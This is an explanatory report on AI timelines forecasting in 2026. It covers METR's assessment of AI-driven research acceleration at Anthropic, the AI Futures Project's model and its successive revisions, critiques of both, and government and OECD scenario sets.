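titotal's conclusion is that people should not base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor a good record behind it. They think even the wide ranges in *AI 2027* severely understate the uncertainty, and they declined to offer a forecast of their own because precise dates would make people overconfident and leave them "blindsided" by whatever happens. They advise choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and avoiding actions that would turn out disastrously if one were badly wrong.

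The AI Futures Project answers that people can't avoid relying on some view of timing. Law school, for example, costs a lot now for benefits spread over a career, so someone who ignores advanced AI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming it is far off. The group thinks an explicit model with intuitive corrections is better than intuition alone, and other people can find its mistakes, as titotal did. It compares its work to war games about Taiwan, which help armed forces prepare even though nobody expects the games to predict a war.

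The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. The AI Futures Project generally endorses robust plans and accepts that its ranges are somewhat too narrow. But it objects that "extreme uncertainty" can't guide planning until someone specifies what it covers. Spreading the probability of advanced AI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years would justify very different plans from giving some weight to the short timelines common among AI company staff.

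A robust plan may also not exist for AI policy, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal that accepts most of the technical criticism. What is politically possible within five years differs greatly from what is possible over several decades, so a plan that hedges between short and long timelines may do badly under both, and doing nothing is also a bet. The reply concedes that overreacting to short timelines might be the worse error in policy, since a false alarm damages credibility.

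Which advice is more useful depends on the decision. An agency that needs 36 months to prepare for a working-year horizon will be too late whether doubling times stay constant (28 months) or shrink (21 months). It should look for a faster plan, as titotal's advice would suggest, without waiting for anyone to settle the growth assumption. If it needs only 18 months, it will be ready in either case. But if it needs 24, its plan works only if doubling times stay constant, and even a rough probability that they shrink would help it decide how much to spend on a faster plan.

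## METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic in 2026

The AI 2027 timelines model assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The forecasters had to judge the size of that effect because outsiders had little data on research inside the leading companies. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its internal research data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from AI.

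### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen employees. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data they saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

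The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has added many internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year of progress equals about 23 months at the old pace, so a forecaster who had extended the old trend in October 2025 would have been almost eleven months behind a year later.

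That interval is conditional on METR's main method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and a value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The low end therefore depends more on how one analyses the scores than on the statistical uncertainty within the main analysis.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
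| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone could be the better guide.

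The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and applies to well-specified tasks. It is based partly on evidence that METR could not publish. Most METR staff on the project came to share it, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

### A single jump or a faster pace

Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. thezvi was always sceptical of this less dramatic reading but grants that it is possible. A company might get such a jump by training a larger model, without doing research any faster.

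The two readings are hard to tell apart. Suppose scores had been rising by one point a month until October 2025. After that, they could have kept rising at that pace and also jumped six points in April 2026, or the pace could have doubled to two points a month. Either way, scores in April would be 12 points higher than in October.

| Points gained since October 2025 | One jump | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
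| April 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| October 2026 | 18 | 24 |
| October 2027 | 30 | 48 |

In April, a one-time jump and a doubled pace look identical, and only results from later models can distinguish them. A forecaster who mistakes a doubled pace for a jump will raise the whole forecast line by six points, and the forecast will then fall further below the actual results every month.

METR had some of those later models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August–September and September–October. thezvi argues that the single jump no longer fits once unreleased models are on the chart.

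The estimated speed-up changed less. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card released with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR attributes its higher figure of 1.9 to data from new unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is well inside the confidence interval, so the new data matter mainly for the shape of the curve. But those data cover only a few models over about four months, and in so short a record a second jump could look much like a steeper slope.

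Claude Fable 5.2, released four days after METR's assessment, set a record on Epoch AI's index. The record is consistent with a faster pace but can't establish one. People outside the company have to wait for releases to see public evidence of its progress, while the unreleased models may already be helping with the next round of research.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Growth in training compute could explain the faster progress only if that growth had itself sped up. Anthropic trains its models with more compute every year, and this growth also contributed to the earlier trend. If training compute had grown fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, it would have added about the same amount to progress in each period. METR had training-compute figures for each domain, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, and is confident that faster compute growth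 did not cause the acceleration.

Ruling out that explanation does not show that AI caused the speed-up, since hiring, better training methods or more compute for experiments could also raise the pace. METR therefore also relies on interviews, surveys and internal data, which it considers consistent with AI use doubling the pace of progress. Staff said that AI mostly helped researchers, and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of the speed-up.

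METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without that extra help would have run at 1.2 times the old pace, so the newer AI systems would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The same share gives a factor of about 1.2 if the overall acceleration was 1.3, and about 2.1 if it was 3. These factors exclude any help researchers were already getting from AI in 2024 and 2025.

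The 80% also applies only to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. AI's contribution grew afterwards, so different causes may have started and sustained the acceleration. A test for a break in the scores can't show whether they did.

### Why twelvefold productivity is not twelvefold progress

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains differ from a speed-up of the whole company.

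METR had raised similar concerns in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers (METR, 2026). In a METR experiment the year before, open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Inexperience with AI partly explains that error, so Anthropic's staff, who have plenty of experience, may be less prone to it.

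Accurate answers would not solve the problem. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for a researcher's own work and five for experiments to run. If AI makes the researcher's part twelve times as fast, the project still takes about 5.4 weeks, which is only 1.8 times as fast. The researcher can fill the waiting time with other projects, but those need computing power too.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a stricter test. The test is whether Anthropic would value its AI systems as much as having no AI but every technical employee doing four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood calls this "4x serial labor acceleration" and thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had achieved it.

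METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the gain from code instead of opinions, in a note with which some of his colleagues disagree. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company itself, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, calls that figure almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. Kwa's simplest model assumes that only coding has sped up:

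researcher's gain = Mᵝ

M is the increase in code output and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is about 2.8. For the next step, from researchers to research, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

gain in pace = (researcher's gain)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

Holding compute fixed isolates the effect of AI assistance:

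| Researcher's gain | Gain in the pace of research |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 3.9 |

Under this formula, researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive for the pace to double. The poll answer of 12 would imply a pace above the high figure that METR said would not surprise it. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 implies that the pace increases by a factor of about 1.7, the same factor that METR's doubling and its 80% share imply. The agreement is partly luck, because Kwa estimated the effect of coding agents alone, for an earlier quarter and against an older baseline.

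Kwa also tested the form of his model by varying how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, from fairly poorly to fairly well. The researcher's gain stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. The estimate is more sensitive to β, which he kept at one half throughout and says a more thorough analysis should vary. In the simplest model, the gain is 1.9 if coding takes 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it takes 70%.

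The line count may also mislead. Kwa's central estimate, which is admittedly rough and comes from METR's earlier experiment, is that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If so, the gain drops to roughly 1.8–2.1 in a version of the model that separates routine code from high-stakes code. Researchers may also use AI to produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, which may be nice to have but does little for the research.

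### Anthropic's estimate in August

Anthropic had published a lower estimate three months earlier. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains.

METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that version's central estimate as just under two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but readers of the public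 version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

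For the August figure, Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR later compared progress with an earlier period when researchers already had some AI help. If the pace of progress has doubled since 2024–2025 and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI's total effect could therefore be above or below a factor of two, depending on how much AI had contributed before.

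### Where the estimate could be wrong

METR studied one company. The figure of 1.4 for all developers comes from benchmark scores and doesn't show how much AI speeds up research at OpenAI or Google.

The AECI mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, so the acceleration may be smaller on open-ended work. METR also notes that the index could understate the acceleration, because its growth has sometimes been slower than growth in real-world effects. Some growth rates appeared to have risen further just before the assessment ended, and more automation of research could raise them more.

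The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter higher than the pace METR measured for that period, the speed-up would be about 1.5 times rather than 1.9. Part of the apparent acceleration would then be a return to normal, and forecasters would have less reason to expect it to continue.

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current assessment. An obstacle that has not yet taken effect would not show up in the past year's scores.

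Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says Anthropic wanted to remove confidential details that might help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful. It would also show other developers how to go faster, McCandlish said, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

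That is a coherent reason, though the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. thezvi infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published scores. That may be true, but METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

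### Replies to the assessment

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a firmer view than METR's formal review took of the July models. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Thezvi wasn't surprised by the result but reports that it led many people to expect advanced AI sooner.

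When McCandlish replied on 5 November, he promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its own pace and where it stood relative to its safety policy. Such a report would let outsiders compare Anthropic's assessment of its progress with METR's, but Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would also apply to its own report. On 20 November METR returned to models that anyone can use, and Kinniment and colleagues concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

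## The AI Futures Model and its revisions during 2026

By the time METR began its work at Anthropic, the AI Futures Project had replaced the timelines model behind *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model of December 2025. The new model simulates both when AI reaches each milestone and how much AI speeds up AI research, so METR's measurement could test part of the model before AI reached any of the milestones. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times during 2026, each time towards earlier dates.

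### From automated coding to research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder (AC), when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In the third, AI keeps improving itself until it reaches superintelligence or progress gradually stops.

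All three stages depend on effective compute, the product of training computation and software efficiency. For the first stage, the forecasters relate METR's time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. They guess which 80% horizon an AC would need and use that relationship to find the effective compute required. The AC's forecast arrival date then depends on how fast effective compute grows. Shortages of chips, energy or investment would slow that growth, and AI help with research would speed it up.

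Coding is only one part of research. The second stage depends on what the authors call research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. In simplified form:

research progress = number of experiments × value of each experiment

Automated coders increase the number of experiments until the company runs short of computing power. Better research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, makes each experiment more valuable without requiring more chips. Both create a feedback loop by making software more efficient, which makes the next AI system better at coding and at choosing experiments.

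Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves relative to how quickly good ideas become harder to find. This balance is measured by b, the ratio of the time one doubling of research speed takes to the time the previous doubling took, counting only improvements in taste after full automation. In the *AI 2027* model, b was about 0.7. Its median is 1.2 in the new model with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors.

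If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and about 45 months when each takes 1.2 times as long. Progress in the full model is faster than the 45-month figure suggests because the model also includes growing computing power and some further gains from coding. The simulated runs vary widely around the median. In 38% of them, each doubling takes less time than the last, and 17% are at least as aggressive as the *AI 2027* model.

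Those percentages come from Monte Carlo simulation. Each forecaster enters distributions for inputs such as the current doubling time of the horizon, the horizon an AC needs, and how fast taste improves. Only some of these are based on data, and the authors call the rest intuitive guesses. Anyone can change the inputs on the project's website.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Lifland's runs gave a median of late 2030 for AC, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved his dates one year later, to 2030 for AC and 2031 for SAR.

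### Why the new model was slower

To compare the two models, the authors ran both with Lifland's median settings and the older milestone, the superhuman coder. The old time-horizon method gave January 2027 if doublings got easier and September 2028 if they didn't. The new model gave December 2031. The delay is therefore between three and five years, and the authors broke down the larger figure:

| Change | Delay |
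|---|---|
| Smaller speed-ups from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a limit on research | about 1 year |

The first row combines two corrections. The old model included an unnoticed assumption that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast indefinitely. That is too optimistic, because each further gain in efficiency takes more work than the last. The old model also overstated the effect on research of AI systems halfway to the superhuman coder. About half of this error came from the coding mistake that titotal's critique had helped to expose, and the rest came from an optimistic choice of formula.

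The authors say the delay came mostly from better modelling, and that new evidence since April 2025 explains little of it.

### How fast doublings get easier

The new model kept the old one's most disputed assumption. In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa warned that the model's results are highly sensitive to a single input, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". This is the ratio of the difficulty of one doubling of the time horizon to that of the previous doubling. Changing it can move the forecast for the first AC from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on its value.

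The calculation uses the geometric series from the *AI 2027* dispute, in which each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took. If AC is ten doublings away, the first takes 5.5 months and effective compute grows steadily, AC arrives after 36 months with a multiple of 0.9, 55 months with a multiple of 1 and 88 months with a multiple of 1.1.

Kokotajlo had run a similar check by replacing his accelerating horizon trend with a plain exponential, which moved the model's AC date from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the exponential gave 2030. He said he was "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend and would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, if anyone had measured it regularly.

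He also doubted that the faster trend since 2024 was the start of an upward curve. Other benchmarks had sped up as well, and he expected the boost from reinforcement learning to fade. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

### The revisions of April and August

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC 2030 | AC mid-2032 | New model of how AI speeds up research |
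| April 2026 | AC mid-2028 | AC mid-2030 | Shorter doubling times, and a lower horizon requirement for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | AC November 2027 | AC January 2030 | Measures based on coding speed-up and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The last row uses a harder milestone, so the final step is larger than the difference in dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the earlier medians as late 2029 and early 2032, slightly sooner than the dates in the December post.

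In April, both forecasters shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. They did so because METR's new task set had steepened the trend and new models had continued to follow it. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder (AC) would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

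In a simple extrapolation, the faster doubling time matters more than the lower horizon requirement. Starting from an 80% horizon of two hours, reaching three working years takes 11.6 doublings, or 64 months at the old rate. Kokotajlo's new doubling time alone reduces that to 46 months, and the lower requirement then removes another six months. The lower requirement is harder to defend, because it is based on an impression of one model and METR cannot measure the horizon an AC needs.

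The August revision, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to get away from that problem. It added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and gave it the most weight. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the authors extrapolate the part above 1:

months to AC = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U the uplift at AC and d the doubling time of the part above 1. Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and five months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Changing one input at a time moves the date as follows:

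| Input changed | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift at AC of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |

The target now matters much less than it did with time horizons, where Lifland's range for the required horizon spanned a factor of more than 10,000. The main uncertainty is now the present uplift, which is an improvement because researchers can measure today's uplift but can only guess at the horizon an AC will need. The two extreme values in the table come from a METR study, which its researchers thought was biased downwards, and an April survey of Anthropic's staff.

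The doubling time is less certain. Answers from Anthropic's staff had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

The revenue measure assumes that an AI company's revenue grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the model treats as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, or about a year's progress. The model's developers expected this growth to slow and used a rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

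The uplift, revenue and horizon methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same AC date, which he took as some reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs without first working out the dates they would produce, though the authors concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Agreement was also easier to reach than it looks, because the three methods share the same model except for how they set the capability level an AC requires.

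The question being forecast also changed in August, when all the forecasts began to assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some authors had been forecasting what would happen if nobody held AI back, while others had not thought much about whether to assume this. The medians from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable.

### November as a test of the range

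METR published its assessment less than three months after the August revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive among the authors, had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speedup that large by November.

On 10 November, the update's authors all said that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of SAR before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every mental task would arrive before 2028.

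The model gave this result a probability below 4%. A well-calibrated forecaster sees results that unlikely about once in 25 tries, but a forecaster who had given this one a 40% chance should now get at least ten times as much weight relative to the model as before. The miss is serious unless the observation is wrong, and the observation is uncertain. At the low end of METR's estimate, AI's factor would be only about 1.2, which is what the authors assume for May 2026.

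The date ranges held up better than the range for the pace of progress. Kokotajlo's August 80% range for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and nothing has happened to rule out any of it. A forecaster who published only dates would have had nothing to explain in November. The model could be tested early because it also predicted how much AI would speed up research before AC, which Cotra's biological anchors model could not do.

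If METR is right, the December 2025 corrections moved this part of the forecast in the wrong direction. The largest correction lowered the model's estimate of how much AI helps research before it fully automates coding. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI-driven acceleration in November 2026 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though they had corrected that scenario's model for overstating the acceleration. The corrections were sound, because the old code did contain a mistake and returns to research do diminish, but the model evidently still had other errors that made it understate the acceleration.

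In August, the same comparison had shown reality somewhat behind the scenario overall, with AI's effect on software research further behind than most of the other measures. Some of the change since then must come from better information about Anthropic, because the underlying research can't have changed that much in three months.

### Keeping only the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. They did not change the model's structure or input distributions. The median date for SAR among the remaining runs was February 2027, three months after publication.

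In principle, this is a proper use of a probability model. Each run describes a possible world, and a new observation rules some runs out. The forecaster can then use the inputs of the remaining runs to estimate things nobody measured. In the typical remaining run, for example, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

But out of 1,000 runs drawn from Kokotajlo's distribution, fewer than 40 would reach the threshold, and the earliest tenth of the filtered dates would depend on about four of them. Adding more runs would increase the sample but wouldn't make those runs any more trustworthy. They combine extreme values of several inputs, and the forecasters had probably thought less about the extremes than about the medians. A slightly fatter or thinner tail would have looked just as reasonable in August and could give a different answer now.

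The filter also preserves correlations that the authors chose between inputs. In a similar exercise in December, they kept only the runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Of those runs, 35% had a feedback loop stronger than the *AI 2027* model's median, compared with 17% of all runs. This was partly because the authors had specified a correlation between the inputs for coding and those for research taste. At the time, Kokotajlo doubted that short timelines go with a fast final stage, since more computing power would have accumulated if AC came late.

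The filtered runs do poorly on a small test against a second observation. When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to have a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth typical of runs matched only to the November value. Many of the runs behind the February median had therefore reached the right level by a steeper path than Lifland and colleagues believe AI took.

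Filtering on a single value also treats METR's estimate as more exact than METR does. Suppose 3% of runs have a factor near 1.7 and 30% have one near 1.2, and METR's reported estimate was four times as likely if the true factor was 1.7 as if it was 1.2. The runs near 1.2 should then still outweigh those near 1.7 by 30 to 12. Weighting every run by its fit would keep the runs near 1.2 in the forecast, while a filter set at 1.7 discards them.

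Filtering the runs can't reveal a cause that the model leaves out. If part of the acceleration came from something the model has no input for, the surviving runs will reproduce it through inputs that do exist, such as exceptional research taste, and will project the effects of that taste into 2027. The February median is best read as an estimate of what comes next if the model is right and METR's central estimate is exact, and the authors don't adopt it as their forecast.

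### Simpler extrapolations

They set several plainer methods beside it.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching November only | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |
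| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |

The straight-line projection for research taste assumes that the recent pace continues without further acceleration. It still puts SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The November forecast therefore doesn't depend entirely on the feedback loop, though it does depend on the recent pace being real and on taste improving steadily with it.

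The staff estimates give the latest date. It may be too early, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them, or too late, because a plain exponential may understate self-reinforcing growth. The method based on ECI points gives December if the staff estimates are accurate, and July if AI contributed almost nothing to research a year earlier and the whole speed-up has come since.

As in August, the methods mostly agree. They also share much of their evidence, because they rely on METR's assessment, staff self-reports or figures that Anthropic chose to publish. A mistaken view of Anthropic would therefore skew several of their results in the same direction.

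Tom Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year if a "software-only singularity" takes place, in which better software alone keeps speeding up the search for still better software, with no extra chips. This condition is demanding. In the closest equivalent in the December model, where only research taste improves, 38% of Lifland's runs sped up. The toy model helps to show how quickly AI would progress if this feedback loop were strong enough, but it doesn't address whether the loop will be.

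*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) addresses that second question by splitting the loop into three steps. A higher ECI score leads to more research labour, more labour leads to more total research effort, and more effort leads to a higher score. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the ECI score came with a large rise in labour.

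Davidson remains cautious about the second step. Anthropic achieved a speed-up of about two without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the view that such a shortage would stop the speed-up early. It doesn't rule out a shortage that limits progress later, which he always found more plausible. Some better algorithms may also appear only when companies train larger models, in which case the supply of chips would limit how fast research can advance.

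On the third step, Davidson raised his estimate slightly because reinforcement learning had allowed the same amount of effort to produce more progress. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimates by more, because something else must have made progress faster. In his revised version, he still updates strongly towards shorter timelines and moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

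### Where the model went wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in both the model's input values and its structure. They call this analysis highly preliminary and draw no strong conclusions from it. One of their leading candidate causes concerns coding as AI nears the AC milestone. They also infer that each additional ECI point has recently raised AI's contribution to research by a larger factor than before, which matches Davidson's first step.

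Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecasts for the first time in the August revision, had already listed some possible causes that the model did not take into account. He cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The model's figures for computing power and staff dated from December, and he had since come to expect more investment. He also mentioned a rumoured backlog of pretraining gains that might lift progress above its trend in 2026.

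These explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI's research taste is better than the model assumed, the acceleration should continue and probably strengthen. If the acceleration came from a backlog of pretraining gains, it would end when the backlog ran out. AI also wouldn't have caused that acceleration, so a backlog can explain the miss only if METR's 80% share is too high. Until someone can tell the explanations apart, changing the model's inputs to fit November would mostly hide the problem.

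### Too much updating, or too little before

Others reached similar conclusions by rougher methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Such an extrapolation is very sensitive to its starting figure. The authors' figures were 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, so the part above 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months. If it keeps growing at that rate, research will run at almost ten times its old pace by November 2027. If the May figure was really 1.4, which almost no one could have distinguished from 1.2 at the time, the same method gives about three times the old pace.

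By contrast, thezvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a real possibility. But thezvi also thinks many of the November revisions were months overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration openly, and a reader who believed them would have learned little more from METR.

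Both complaints can be right. A forecaster who ignored good evidence until November should have changed their forecast substantially when METR confirmed it, and could still have changed it too much. For the AI Futures Project, the first complaint is easier to support, because it already had the Anthropic survey in August and deliberately discounted it. That was reasonable given how badly developers had misjudged their own speed in METR's earlier experiment. The second complaint depends on how much forecasters should rely on a heavily redacted assessment of one company.

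Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that METR's report "is missing too much", and describes critics who question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Even Cotra, who expects fast progress, called for far more and better concrete evidence.

Naam's comparison of METR's trend with real work also covers Google. It is evidence against the horizon method, which the AI Futures Project had already demoted in August. It is less relevant to the November revision, because Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI. A company's research could also speed up while its AI still fails at long tasks, if people give the AI the short tasks and do the rest themselves.

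Failure to reach SAR by the end of 2027 would not settle the argument either. *AI #194*, by thezvi, draws a comparison with Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility. That defence works well for someone who puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%. It works less well for the AI Futures Project, which called SAR in 2027 likely. However, the project's forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the project is urging the industry to pause. If companies take that advice, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

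## Scenario sets made for planners, and the probabilities put on them

The AI Futures Project's forecasts describe when AI might reach a few milestones if nobody slows it down. A finance ministry or a school system can't base its plans on those dates, so planners often use a set of scenarios, which are short accounts of different futures they can test a policy against. The UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios in July 2026 as *AI Scenarios 2030*, a shared baseline for government departments. They range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off in AI progress, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Some teams that build scenario sets give each scenario a probability, and others refuse to.

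### Four classes of scenario from the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published its scenario set on 3 February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates each class on the OECD's nine capability indicators, on which a score of 5 means roughly human level.

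| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
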